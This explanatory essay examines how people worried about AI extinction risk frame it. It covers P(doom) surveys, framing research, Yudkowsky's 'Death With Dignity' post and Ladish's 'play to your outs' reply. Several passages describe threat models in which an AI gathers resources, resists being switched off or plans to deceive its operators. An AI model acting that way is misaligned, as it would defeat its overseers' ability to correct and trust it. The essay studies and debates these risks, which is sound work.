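# How AI safety advocates frame the risk of human extinction: resignation, alarm, sobriety and hope

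## What a framing of AI risk is

Several companies are trying to build artificial intelligence (AI) that outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. Many researchers, and some of the people who run those companies, think such systems could kill everyone or leave people alive but permanently unable to shape their own future. The term existential risk covers both outcomes, since it means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Those who take the risk seriously disagree about how to feel about it and how to talk about it in public. Some have accepted that efforts to prevent catastrophe will probably fail, while others think talking about failure is harmful.

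The worry starts from the alignment problem, which Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defines as the challenge of getting AI systems to reliably pursue human values and interests. Even without malice, a system that plans far better than people do, and whose goal differs somewhat from the one its makers intended, would have reason to gather resources and keep anyone from switching it off, since both help with almost any goal. Researchers call this tendency instrumental convergence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes two well-known versions of the argument. In one, the philosopher Nick Bostrom points out that human bodies consist of atoms an AI could use. In the other, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, describes an AI that "simply doesn't care about us much either way" and wipes people out while pursuing some other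 goal. Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues have described a slower route, gradual disempowerment, in which several of society's systems each drift away from human control.

### How likely people think it is

People in the field half-jokingly use the term P(doom), short for "probability of doom", for a person's estimate of how likely AI is to cause an existential catastrophe. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky above 95%, the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio at 20%, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, at 10%, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun below 0.01%.

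Such lists look more exact than they are. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google to speak freely about AI, is at 10–20% on that list but at 50% in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) attaches the lower figure to extinction within three decades, whereas other people's estimates of "doom" include permanent disempowerment and have no time limit.

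Surveys of less famous people show much the same spread. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) gave each researcher one of three wordings of the extinction question. The most general asked how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reanalyzed the 1,321 answers to that wording and found a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers between 0% and 70%. One of the narrower wordings drew a median of 10%, although a special case can't be more likely than the general one. Different people answered each version, so no respondent was inconsistent, but the gap suggests that many of them had no settled number.

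Grace and colleagues collected those answers in October 2023, a long time ago in this field. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a panel survey from May and June 2026, concerned a different event, an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the chance of one by 2100 at 2% if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and at 10% if it progresses rapidly. Much of the disagreement about the risk of catastrophe may therefore come from disagreement about how fast AI will progress.

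Chatbots' answers to the question vary much less than people's. Kauk asked 241 language models the general version, and their answers clustered around 10%, with the middle 90% of models between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks the models are probably reproducing what people have written, including polls of experts, and warns that their answers may give the impression of a consensus that does not exist among humans.

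To study why experts differ so much, Field surveyed 111 of them and measured their agreement with nine statements instead of asking for probabilities. The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents see AI as a controllable tool that people can always turn off, while others see it as a potentially uncontrollable agent that will develop drives of its own. The clusters are not neatly divided, however. 77% of respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least about a fifth must have agreed with both.

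Field also found that 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name, and that people less familiar with it tended to worry less. Field infers from this that some scepticism comes from not knowing the literature. That may be right, but the correlation is weak (–0.23 between familiarity and calling the risks overstated), and the causation could be reversed, since worried people have more reason to read about the subject. Only about one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and reading a short passage on AI risk did not clearly change their minds.

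Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to break the arguments of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into premises. The two sides of the existential risk debate disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and much less about values. LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects countermeasures to keep pace with each new danger, as spam filters did with spam, while Yampolskiy holds that nobody can guarantee the safety of a self-modifying system forever and that humanity gets no second try. Podcast guests are not a random sample, but the finding fits the view that a P(doom) is a belief about the world, which evidence could in principle change, and that it does not determine how a person regards the prospect.

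### Estimate, stance and message

People in this debate often conflate estimates, stances and messages. An estimate is how likely someone thinks catastrophe is. A stance is their attitude towards the risk in their own thinking and work. A message is what they tell others about the risk, and in what tone.

Two engineers might both put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% and respond differently. One considers the risk bad but workable, joins an AI company's safety team and sleeps well. The other thinks nobody has the right to take that risk with everyone's life, resigns and campaigns for a ban. They agree on the probability but disagree about whether the risk is acceptable and what to do about it. A third engineer might put the chance at 90% but explain it to a parliamentary committee so calmly that a listener judging by tone would guess this engineer was the least worried of the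 three.

Real cases come close to these. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which trains some of the most capable AI models, and has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation at 10–25%. One list puts Hinton's estimate at 10–20%, and he left the industry. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites Amodei's range as a reason for governments to halt the race that Anthropic is part of. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also notes that lab leaders give rather high probabilities but keep building.

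Someone who thinks the risk is high can still describe it calmly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* puts the risk estimate of Dan Hendrycks, who directs the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, above 80%. In a 2023 press release, Hendrycks said that it was "not too early to put guardrails in place" and to set up institutions. The estimate and the quotation may not date from the same month, but a reader could not infer either from the other.

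In ordinary use, "doomer" can mean someone with a high estimate of the risk, someone who has given up, or someone who frightens people, and a person may fit only one of these descriptions. Koçak and colleagues apply the word to people concerned about existential risk, while Field lists it as an example of name-calling.

### Same facts, or different facts

A framing is a choice of which aspects of a situation to emphasize and what emotional tone to use, without changing the facts. Researchers distinguish two kinds, and the difference affects what an experiment on messages about AI can show.

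Equivalence framing puts the same information into different words. In the classic demonstration, from *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman told students that a disease was expected to kill 600 people and offered two programmes against it. One group of 152 read that programme A would save 200 people, while B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. A second group of 155 read that 400 people would die under programme C, while under D there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would.

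A and C describe the same programme, and so do B and D. Each option saves 200 people on average, yet 72% of the first group chose the sure option and only 22% of the second group did. Tversky and Kahneman explain the reversal by arguing that each additional life saved or lost matters a little less to people than the one before. Saving 200 people for certain therefore feels better than a one-third chance of saving 600. For the same reason, 400 certain deaths feel worse than a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, so people gamble to avoid them.

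Statements about AI can vary in the same way. "A 10% chance that AI kills everyone" and "a 90% chance that it does not" describe the same estimate, and with about eight billion people alive, "800 million expected deaths" describes it too. But the choice of wording is not quite neutral. In *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, Brugman (2025) reports Sher and McKenzie's finding that listeners learn something about what a speaker thinks from which of several logically equivalent phrasings the speaker chooses. For example, a scientist who says "90% safe" sounds as if they want to go ahead.

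Emphasis framing puts different facts in front of the audience. In the standard account, Entman's *Framing* (1993), to frame is to "select some aspects of a perceived reality and make them more salient", and so to promote a definition of the problem, a cause, a moral judgement or a remedy. Entman's example was American news during the cold war, which picked out certain foreign civil wars as problems, blamed communist rebels, condemned them as aggressors and recommended support for the other side. What a frame omits may matter as much as what it includes, because audiences seldom think of the missing alternatives themselves.

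Most framings of AI risk are of this second kind. The treaty proposal puts extinction first, attributes the danger to a race between developers and calls for worldwide coordination to stop it. Someone who opens with the diseases AI might cure gives the audience different information, though they may hold the same P(doom) as someone presenting the proposal. By Brugman's account, emphasis frames also make up about nine in ten of the frames tested in political communication experiments. They resemble real politics more closely than rewordings do, but some scholars object that their effects may not be framing effects, since the audience received different information. If a hopeful text about AI persuades more people than a frightening one, the cause may be its tone or the cures it describes.

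Professionals, users and journalists also compete over how AI is framed, each pushing the interpretation they favour. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026) describes this using the sociological idea of a framing contest. The study draws on interviews with 57 AI professionals and an analysis of millions of news articles and posts. One of the three main contests it found is over whether to slow AI development down or speed it up.

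### The speakers and their framings

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded and Nate Soares now leads as president, gives some of the highest estimates of extinction risk and speaks most bluntly. The frontier labs, companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable models, warn of the danger while building the systems themselves. Campaign groups such as PauseAI want development to stop or slow.

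In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, academic critics argue that speculation about extinction draws attention away from discrimination, lost privacy and threats to labour rights. They can point to a survey in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, in which only 3% of AI researchers named existential risk when asked openly what worried them most. This is consistent with the median of 5% that Grace and colleagues found, because a researcher can give extinction a one in twenty chance and still worry more about something already happening. But it does show how much answers can depend on whether the question mentions extinction.

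The best-known attempt at a common message is the one-sentence Statement on AI Risk, which the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced on 30 May 2023: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority ..." Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it, as did Hinton and Bengio, but no leader of Meta did. According to the preamble, as reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a short text might open up discussion.

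In Entman's terms, the sentence defines a problem and ranks it. It contains no probability, culprit or policy, which is presumably why people who build AI systems and people who want those systems stopped could both sign it. The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war places AI among dangers that governments already plan for. The press release's headline went further and put the risk "on Scale with Nuclear War", whereas the signatories had agreed only that both deserve priority.

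Beyond that one sentence, people who take the risk seriously frame it in five main ways. Some are resigned, accepting that humanity will probably fail but working anyway. Others admit that success is unlikely but look for any strategy that could still work. Those who choose alarm say as plainly as they can that AI could kill everyone. Advocates of sobriety want measured language, stated uncertainty and no talk of doom. Others lead with hope, describing a good future worth the effort of reaching safely.

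Resignation and playing for long odds are mainly stances, while alarm, sobriety and hope are mainly messages. One person can therefore combine a stance with a message. For example, a researcher who privately expects to lose may still give a cheerful talk about the world after the problem is solved.

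## Accepting that humanity will probably fail, and working anyway

The best-known statement of resignation is a post Yudkowsky published on 1 April 2022 on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. In the title, he announced a new "Death With Dignity" strategy for MIRI. He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment and would hardly even try, so people who cared should aim to help it die with slightly more dignity. The hundreds of comments on the post include some of the best criticism of the idea and a clarification of what he meant.

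### The argument

The argument starts from a very low estimate of survival. After years of work on alignment, MIRI knew it had no solution, and Yudkowsky thought no rival approach would succeed in time. One example was interpretability research, which tries to work out what an AI system is doing from the numbers inside it. He expected that, at best, somebody at DeepMind would see signs that a new system might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers would ask what to do, and nobody would know how to build a system without the problem. Because the signs would be uncertain and competitors close behind, the managers would carry on. Even if DeepMind and Anthropic did stop, he thought, Facebook's AI laboratory would destroy the world about a year later.

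Much of this pessimism comes from the belief that people get only one attempt. In the comments, Yudkowsky imagined a time loop that let researchers try again after each failure. He thought that he, Soares, a few others and possibly even LeCun could then solve the problem.

Yudkowsky argued that people find it hard to keep working when survival is so unlikely that doubling the chance only takes it "from 0% to 0%". He therefore proposed that they work towards a more dignified death for humanity, a goal on which they could still make progress. In his sense, humanity dies with more dignity if researchers at least warn the managers of the fatal project than if nobody tries to develop a warning. He did not regret MIRI's failed work, because without it people might have died wondering whether one serious attempt would have been enough.

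Yudkowsky also had a practical reason to keep working. He allowed that he might be wrong about something fundamental in a way that made the problem easier, but people could benefit only if they had already done the research and learned to cooperate. He warned readers not to count on such a mistake, since an engineer who misunderstands rocketry usually gets an explosion rather than a better rocket.

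Some people who take the risk seriously reject the first premise. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *Success without dignity* that humanity has a nontrivial chance of avoiding an AI takeover even in a "minimal-dignity" future, where the field studying misaligned AI hardly grows. If Karnofsky is right, the second premise is also wrong, because doubling a nontrivial chance is worth the effort without a substitute goal.

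### Why it was not advice to give up

In the post, Yudkowsky asked whether dying with dignity meant accepting death and not fighting a hopeless battle. "Don't be ridiculous," he answered, since that would not improve the odds of survival. He did admit to trying less hard than before. He had worked himself to exhaustion when the chances looked closer to even, and now felt he could be a little kind to himself. Many readers took the post as a surrender, and some still do. João (2025), in *Debugging Despair ~> A bet about Satisfaction and Values*, wrote that Yudkowsky had "admitted defeat".

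He wanted people to prepare for a "miracle", by which he meant any surprise that showed his view of the problem to be too gloomy. In a discussion MIRI had published the previous November, he gave the example of a trustworthy team that could run large machine-learning experiments without publishing them. He wanted such a team because he thought almost any such surprise would require one.

The date caused further confusion. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, posted a clarification that Yudkowsky and Soares endorsed. He said that only the title and the final answer were jokes, and that the rest was an honest account of Yudkowsky's views and of an attitude Yudkowsky found motivating. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk and did not require its staff to think in terms of dignity. The largest part of its research leadership, weighted by influence over decisions, did think success very unlikely,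 but this pessimism was not new. Soares had reportedly put the chance of success at 5% in 2014. MIRI's researchers also disagreed about the risk. Of the five who had answered a 2021 survey by Bensinger, three put it between 66% and 70% and two at 96% or more.

Bensinger also confirmed that "0%" was not a literal figure. He would have been shocked to learn that Yudkowsky put the chance of success at one in a billion, but he thought one in 100,000 was possible. The size of the chance matters to anyone deciding whether to work on the problem. With about eight billion people alive, doubling a survival chance of 0.1% would save eight million lives on average, while doubling a chance of one in a billion would save eight. No individual can expect to double the chance alone, but even a thousandth of the first figure is 8,000 lives.

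Some commenters thought it was more dignified to enjoy the remaining time than to keep working on something futile. Bensinger agreed that a small enough chance of success would justify stopping, but thought one in 100 was far too high. The disagreement is partly about values, since he was counting the whole long-term future and others cared much less about it, although the eight million lives are those of people already alive.

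### Measuring dignity in bits

Yudkowsky gave dignity a unit. If *p* is the probability that humanity survives, the odds of survival are *p*/(1 − *p*), and the log odds are

L = log₂(*p*/(1 − *p*)).

At 50% the odds are even and L is zero. Each additional bit doubles the odds, which almost doubles the probability when *p* is small. So Yudkowsky could credit a project that takes humanity "from 0% to 0%" with one bit of dignity. The zeros must be rounded, because at a probability of exactly zero L is minus infinity and doubling the odds leaves them at zero.

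One bit buys very different amounts of survival depending on where it starts:

| Chance of survival before | After one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

A project that doubles the odds of survival earns one bit of dignity whether the chance starts at 0.1% or 50%, but it raises the chance about 167 times as much when starting from 50%. Yudkowsky worked hardest when he thought the chance was around 50% because, he said, effort makes more difference to the chance there.

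When the chance of survival is very low, small gains make larger ones possible later. Ten bits raise a chance of 0.1% to just over 50%. The first bit adds a tenth of a percentage point and the tenth adds almost 17 points, but the tenth would add far less without the other nine. Yudkowsky, however, expected a handful of projects to contribute only a few bits between them, followed by more bad news and then extinction.

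The unit can also help people with very different estimates of the risk agree about how useful a piece of work is. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher whose plans Yudkowsky had dismissed in the post, disagreed with most of the post's factual claims and disliked most of its words, but he liked this feature. He imagined a breakthrough that cut his own estimate of the risk from 20% to 10% and Yudkowsky's from 99% to 98%. That is a drop of ten percentage points for Christiano and one for Yudkowsky, but they would nearly agree on the breakthrough's value in bits, at about 1.2 and 1.0.

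Another commenter compared the situation to opening a combination lock in the dark without knowing how many dials it has. Learning one digit makes a correct guess ten times as likely, which is about 3.3 bits of progress whether the lock has three dials or ten.

Such agreement depends on assumptions about the problem. It is exact if success requires research above some threshold of quality and the achievable quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with fairly thick tails. Under a normal distribution, whose tails are thinner, the same improvement is worth more bits to the pessimist. Raising average quality by one standard deviation would lift a 50% chance to 84%, a gain of 2.4 bits, but it would lift a 0.13% chance to 2.3%, a gain of 4.1 bits. Someone who thinks a line of research cannot work at all will give it no bits, even if an optimist rates it highly.

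### Where the measure misleads

If people know the starting probability and how each project would change it, projects rank the same whether their effects are measured in bits or percentage points, because L rises whenever *p* does. The rankings can differ when people are unsure how bad the situation is.

Suppose someone thinks humanity's chance of survival is equally likely to be 50% or 0.1%. One project would add one bit if the chance is 50% and nothing if it is 0.1%, for an expected gain of half a bit, or 8.3 percentage points of survival. A second project would add two bits if the chance is 0.1% and nothing if it is 50%, for an expected gain of one bit, but only about 0.15 percentage points. Anyone who maximizes expected bits will choose the second project, although the first raises the expected chance of survival by over 50 times as much.

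The mistake is averaging the log odds of the two cases. The correct method is to calculate the overall probability first, then convert it to log odds. The first project then raises the overall chance of survival from about 25% to 33%, a gain of 0.58 bits, and the second adds about 0.01 bits. This method is compatible with Yudkowsky's definition, which refers to humanity's log odds of survival. But a person who has settled emotionally into the grim case may never consider the first project.

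A commenter on the post raised a related problem. A coin toss between survival chances of 0.1% and 1% gives 0.55% overall, which is better than a certain 0.5%. Averaging the log odds reverses the ranking, because it makes the coin toss equal to a certain 0.32%. By the same arithmetic, finding out which chance is the true one would lower the log odds by about 0.8 bits on average, even though the knowledge harms nobody. A researcher who took this seriously would have a reason not to investigate how dangerous AI is.

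Yudkowsky replied that the ultimate aim was still to raise the probability of survival, and that bits were a short-term goal while that probability was very low. He compared this to a gambler who expects many more good bets and so will not stake everything on a 51% chance of doubling the money, because losing would rule out the later bets. Similarly, people who expect many more chances to improve the odds a little, and none to improve them a lot at once, should collect bits.

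The commenter answered that people who really expected to gain many bits should already be more hopeful. If they foresee ten bits of progress from 0.1%, their estimate today should be nearer 50%. This is a good objection to treating bits as a forecast, but bits can still track progress, and the commenter agreed that they could guide step-by-step improvement. Log odds therefore suit a person who wants to see progress on a problem that looks hopeless, but the overall probability is a safer guide for choosing between projects.

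### Honesty and ethics in a hopeless situation

Much of the post concerns what desperate people might feel entitled to do. Yudkowsky had an imaginary questioner ask whether to tell everyone that things are fine, so that the public would stay calm and supporters would keep giving money. He answered that if good people lie, nobody can learn anything from what they say, and they lose the ability to coordinate even with one another. If an unexpected chance of survival then appeared, they would need people they had misled for years to believe them at once.

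One reader objected that this proves too much. A person who usually tells the truth still conveys information, and people do not notice every lie. Another replied that asking someone who believes the world is at stake is like asking prisoners on death row whether they are innocent. If that person would lie for a good enough cause, listeners have reason to doubt the statements they most need to rely on, even if everything else the person says is true. The reply seems right about AI risk, because outsiders can't easily check what a specialist tells them.

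Yudkowsky used a different argument against breaking other moral rules, writing, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." A desperate person might justify almost any act on the grounds that it would save everyone, but that justification depends on the act working, and in a nearly hopeless situation it almost certainly won't. The person would give up their ethics and the world would end anyway.

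He added that people who reason this way tend to count only the obvious consequences. They see that robbing a bank would help the poor, but overlook the chance of getting caught, the damage to trust and what would happen if everyone did it. He thought such people should stop calculating expected benefits and rely on their ordinary sense of right and wrong.

The comments contain a small test of the principle. One person suggested mass propaganda and sabotaging the progress of computer chips to gain time. Yudkowsky asked what the chances were, and observed that under this plan people would do the bad thing and then almost certainly die regardless. He was friendlier to ideas for making humans more intelligent, including one for cloning geniuses or selecting embryos, which he called dignified although he doubted there was time. So he had no objection to a long shot as such. (He did object to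 people assuming that their own long shot will work because everyone dies otherwise, which others dispute.)

The weak point in Yudkowsky's argument is his claim that unethical schemes never help. Another commenter would have accepted breaking moral rules to raise the chance of survival by one in 100,000, which would save 80,000 lives on average. To answer this, Yudkowsky has to maintain that the hidden harms of such schemes outweigh even that benefit. His examples make this plausible, but he offered no systematic evidence. His argument also weakens as the outlook improves, since a lie or a crime could decide the outcome if the chance of survival were 50%. The argument about trust does not weaken in this way, and it gives optimists as much reason to be honest as it gives pessimists.

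Yudkowsky also advised against wailing in the streets, because it would lead others to associate an accurate view of the danger with people who can't control themselves. For years he had avoided saying things that might cause panic, but he thought this had not helped, so he now preferred to speak plainly and accept that some people would react badly. People disagree about whether such talk could drive someone to violence.

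Several readers questioned whether the post met its own standard of honesty. In its last answer, Yudkowsky tells a worried reader that it is all an April Fool's joke, or else a preview of what he might have to say if matters became that desperate. One commenter considered this a lie if Yudkowsky thought the situation was already desperate. Yudkowsky replied that a lie is meant to deceive, and that 1 April is a good day for saying things one can only say in literally false words. Another reader thought the joke let people disbelieve him if they preferred to. But some readers were unsure what he believed, even though the post praises plain speech. Bensinger later called the title a mistake, and thought the line about a preview sounded too plausible to work as a joke.

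### Whether the framing motivates anyone

The most prominent objection in the comments was to the phrase itself. A commenter called AI_WAIFU thought that helping humanity die with dignity was, emotionally, "tantamount to giving up", whatever the odds. The commenter argued that people would not fight as hard for dignity as for a wonderful future, and that the post would probably push them into a gloom that leads to no useful work. In *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, Jeffrey Ladish accepted, for the sake of argument, both the low odds and the aim of raising them, but found the framing "demotivating and depressing" and proposed another. A third critic suggested replacing the word "dignity" with "heroism" throughout, without changing the mathematics.

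That suggestion separates the unit from the mood, which Yudkowsky had combined. Neither the case for log odds nor the case for honesty depends on thinking about death. But he chose a sombre word partly because he thought it would lead people to the right answer faster than a calculation. Someone tempted by a lie or a wild scheme can ask whether it is dignified. "Heroic" might work less well for this, since desperate schemes often feel heroic to the people who think of them.

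One defender of the post argued that people who care about survival but see no good way to achieve it tend to do nothing, and described three ways they could respond. They could try to change their psychology, which is hard. They could persuade themselves that success is likely, but a false belief affects other beliefs and leads to bad decisions. Or they could change their goal from survival to improving the odds of survival, which the defender thought distorts decisions less. This is probably true in most cases, though the example of the two projects shows that the new goal can also distort decisions.

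Bensinger liked both the post and AI_WAIFU's reply to it. He thought the post guards against losing sight of reality, and the reply against losing motivation. He recommended that people try different attitudes and keep whichever works, and said he would not urge the dignity framing on everyone doing good work in the field.

Readers' reports fit this advice. One had assumed that experts had the problem under control, and decided after reading the post to try to solve alignment. A computer science student at MIT wrote that the post had convinced two out of three friends not to work on AI at all. About a year later, one commenter wrote that they would not be surprised if most people who had entered alignment research since then had done so mainly because of the post. Another thought this quite unlikely, while a third, who often met newcomers, said that newcomers cited it more than any other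 post. Commenters are a poor sample of readers, so these comments don't show whether the post recruited more people than it put off.

Others have found comfort in this outlook. *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech written for Secular Solstice, a non-religious midwinter gathering, borrows Yudkowsky's remark that a heroic warning would look better on humanity's tombstone, and his definition of dignity in log odds.

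## Admitting long odds while still aiming to win

Within about a week of Yudkowsky's post, Jeffrey Ladish proposed a different attitude for people who think humanity will probably lose. In *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs*, he borrowed an idea from the trading card game *Magic: The Gathering* that Eli Rose had brought up. An out is a turn of events that would still let a losing player win. When good players are far behind, they identify their outs and play as if one of them will come, even if it probably won't.

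### How a losing card player should play

A 2015 strategy article from Wizards of the Coast, the company that publishes *Magic*, explains the tactic with the example of a losing player who can recover only by drawing End Hostilities, a card that destroys every creature on the table. The player would normally put more creatures on the table, but one who assumes the card will come next turn keeps a creature in hand, where it is safe, and sacrifices another to block an attack.

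If the card doesn't come, the player loses whether or not they prepared for it. If it does, a player who prepared has more life points and a spare creature and will probably win, while one who played normally is low on life points and will probably still lose. Preparing therefore has no downside, whether the deck holds four copies of the card or one.

The article also describes a professional match in which Craig Jones was losing to Olivier Ruel and drew a card that could damage either a creature or Ruel himself. Jones aimed it at Ruel rather than at Ruel's best creature. Killing the creature looked sensible but would only have delayed defeat by a few turns. Jones then drew the only kind of card that could help, and it dealt the last three points of damage.

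Sometimes a player has no outs, meaning no possible draw can win the game. Star City Games' *Winning Games You've Lost* gives an example in which the opponent has eight life points and will win in two turns, while the player can deal at most three points with each new card. The player needs three more cards but will draw only two, so the article recommends conceding.

### The same strategy under another name

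Ladish, who took Yudkowsky's estimate and aim as given, called the two strategies identical. He objected to the name of the goal and what that name brings to mind.

When he searched for "dying with dignity" online, the first results were about terminally ill patients choosing to end their lives. The phrase made him think of someone peaceful who had stopped fighting to survive. A player looking for outs seemed to him careful and engaged, knowing that most possible games end in defeat but trying to win until the game is over.

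The two men also disagreed about hope. Yudkowsky had told readers not to set their hearts on survival, because they probably wouldn't get it. Ladish enjoyed thinking about a glorious future and said it helped him get up in the morning. He thought people could keep that hope and still face the probabilities honestly.

He expected playing to one's outs to consist mostly of looking for them. People might search for alignment methods that could work, exceptionally talented researchers, or policies that would slow the race between developers. He admitted in the comments that he did not know of any outs, but he was working on things that one might require and hoping somebody would find one.

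### When an unlikely assumption is sound

Yudkowsky had already warned against something that sounds very similar. In his post, an imaginary questioner has a clever scheme for saving the world and wants to act as if it will work, since everyone dies if it doesn't. Yudkowsky replies that this person has stopped living in the real world. Ladish agreed, and acknowledged that his own framing might encourage the mistake. He distinguished "comfortable improbabilities" from things that have to go right for humanity to survive. He thought any successful plan would probably need several such things, and that a person could reasonably work on one while doubting that the others would happen.

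Simple arithmetic supports him. Suppose survival requires three things, each with an independent 10% chance: a long pause in AI development, a reliable alignment method and a developer willing to use it. The chance of getting all three is 0.1%. A researcher who doubles the chance of finding the method raises the combined chance to 0.2%, without having to believe that the pause will happen. If other people double the other two chances, the combined chance reaches 0.8%.

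The researcher can also choose projects with the unlikely pause in mind. A method that takes ten years to develop may be useless without a pause but valuable with one. If humanity can't survive without a pause anyway, the researcher loses nothing by choosing work that is useful only if one happens. A Magic: The Gathering player reasons the same way when keeping a creature in hand in case they draw End Hostilities, a card that destroys all creatures in play.

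Suppose a planner faces five unwelcome possibilities, each independent and 80% likely to be true, such as competitors refusing to wait or the planner's favourite method failing on more capable systems. Each time, the planner thinks everyone is doomed if the possibility is true, and so assumes it is false. After five such assumptions, the planner is planning for a world with a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.032%.

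A probability of 0.032% is smaller than 0.1%, but not enormously so, and a low probability alone doesn't make a plan unsound. If all five facts were fatal, humanity could survive only in the world the planner imagines, and preparing for that world would make sense. But people decide too quickly that a fact is fatal. Often it ruins only their own plan, and a different one would work despite it. A plan that could work despite one of the five facts would have a 0.16% chance of applying, five times as high.

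Yudkowsky mainly argued that people accumulate such assumptions without noticing. Even if it were right to stake everything on one improbable assumption, he wrote, people would "get to make exactly one of them, ever". In practice, they make another whenever they get bad news, and they don't keep count. He also thought that humanity was much more likely to be saved by a miracle nobody had predicted than by the particular one somebody had bet on, and that someone who had kept facing the facts would be better placed to use an unexpected one.

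Yudkowsky also heavily discounted clever schemes. He thought that in a field as unforgiving as alignment, a scheme that looked certain to work, even to him, had perhaps a 50% chance in practice, and one that seemed to have a 40% chance had none. He offered no data for these figures, and they matter a great deal to the disagreement. Ladish's approach requires even low estimates to be roughly right. If every apparent 10% is really zero, doubling one of his three chances achieves nothing.

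### A bet on AI arriving late

It can be hard to tell whether a plan's assumptions are necessary or just comfortable, as a recent argument for genetic engineering shows. *FAQ* (2026) argues for altering the human germline, the DNA that parents pass to their children, so that more people are born with exceptional intelligence and might solve alignment or find another way to avoid extinction. But they would need at least 15 or 20 years to grow up, and artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the essay predicts will take over the world soon after someone builds it, may come first. The essay says the work is almost useless if AGI arrives within 15 years, but argues that "we should play to our outs", meaning the remaining ways to win, and that there are few others.

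The essay supports this with a calculation that assumes a 5% chance of AGI arriving in any given year, if it hasn't already. The chance that it has not arrived after *n* years is 0.95ⁿ, which is 12.9% after 40 years and 7.7% after 50. If the new generation would make the world safe in year 50, faster research that brought this forward to year 40 would cut the risk of extinction by about five percentage points. With a yearly chance of 10%, which the essay calls extremely aggressive, the reduction is still about one point.

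This is more careful than the planner's approach of dismissing facts, because the calculation includes the chance that AGI comes late. But the result depends heavily on the assumed yearly chance of AGI. At 20%, which gives even odds of AGI within about three years, the benefit falls to roughly 0.01 percentage points. The calculation also assumes that the technology works and that the people born through it succeed. If the chance of both is 10%, even the five-point benefit shrinks to half a point.

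The essay also makes an argument that doesn't depend on AGI arriving late. It asks whether a person would rather be the 3,000th to work on AI safety, the 300th on AI regulation or the third on human intelligence. Even if most people are right to expect AGI soon, they may all avoid slow projects, which would then have too little money and talent.

### In life, nobody knows all the outs

A *Magic* player can often list all their outs, the cards that would save the game. Joe_Collman, commenting on Ladish's post, thought the comparison's largest weakness was that people trying to prevent extinction from AI cannot do the same. He argued that people who play to the outs they can think of will feel that they are playing to all of them, and may ruin others they never noticed. He recommended that anyone adopting the framing first imagine somebody repeatedly screaming at them that they will never know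 all their outs.

The mathematics shows why this matters. Let *q* be the chance that the hoped-for event happens, and suppose that preparing for it raises the chance of winning in that case from *a* to *b*. Preparing may also lower the chance of winning if the event does not happen, from *r* to *s*. It is worthwhile only if

*q*(*b* − *a*) > (1 − *q*)(*r* − *s*).

In the End Hostilities position, *r* and *s* are both zero, so preparing improves the odds however small *q* is. But suppose *q* is 2% and preparing raises the chance of winning from 20% to 60% if the event happens. That adds 0.8 percentage points to the overall chance. If preparing also removes a 1% chance of surviving in some way nobody has thought of when the event doesn't happen, it lowers the overall chance by 0.98 points, and the player would do better to play normally.

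Another reader concluded that people should not play to their outs until they understand the situation extremely well. This reader would have dropped the framing, since the advice then amounts to learning more about the game. Ladish answered that finding outs was no harder than increasing dignity, because people with no path to victory will probably lose whichever framing they use. He expected that in most worlds where humanity survives, some people worked out what the outs were and played to them.

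Wizards of the Coast advises *Magic* players who don't know their outs to make the game as complicated as possible, so that the opponent has more chances to make a mistake. This works in a game because losing a confused game is no worse than losing an orderly one. A commenter on Ladish's post gave nearly the opposite advice about AI. The commenter thought questionable or complicated plans were as likely to do harm as good, so people should promote alignment research, persuade their friends and volunteer. This seems to be the better advice for AI, where a failed plan can damage other people's work.

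The card comparison also has only one player on the losing side. One reader imagined 100 people without shared leadership, each playing to their own outs and often getting in one another's way. For example, someone counting on a ban might try to make the public distrust AI companies, while someone counting on a safety team inside one of those companies needs the public to trust it. Ladish's reply addressed dangerous plans but did not resolve the coordination problem. Calling the goal dignity does not solve it either, though people who judge a project by its effect on everyone's chances are at least less likely to forget about the others.

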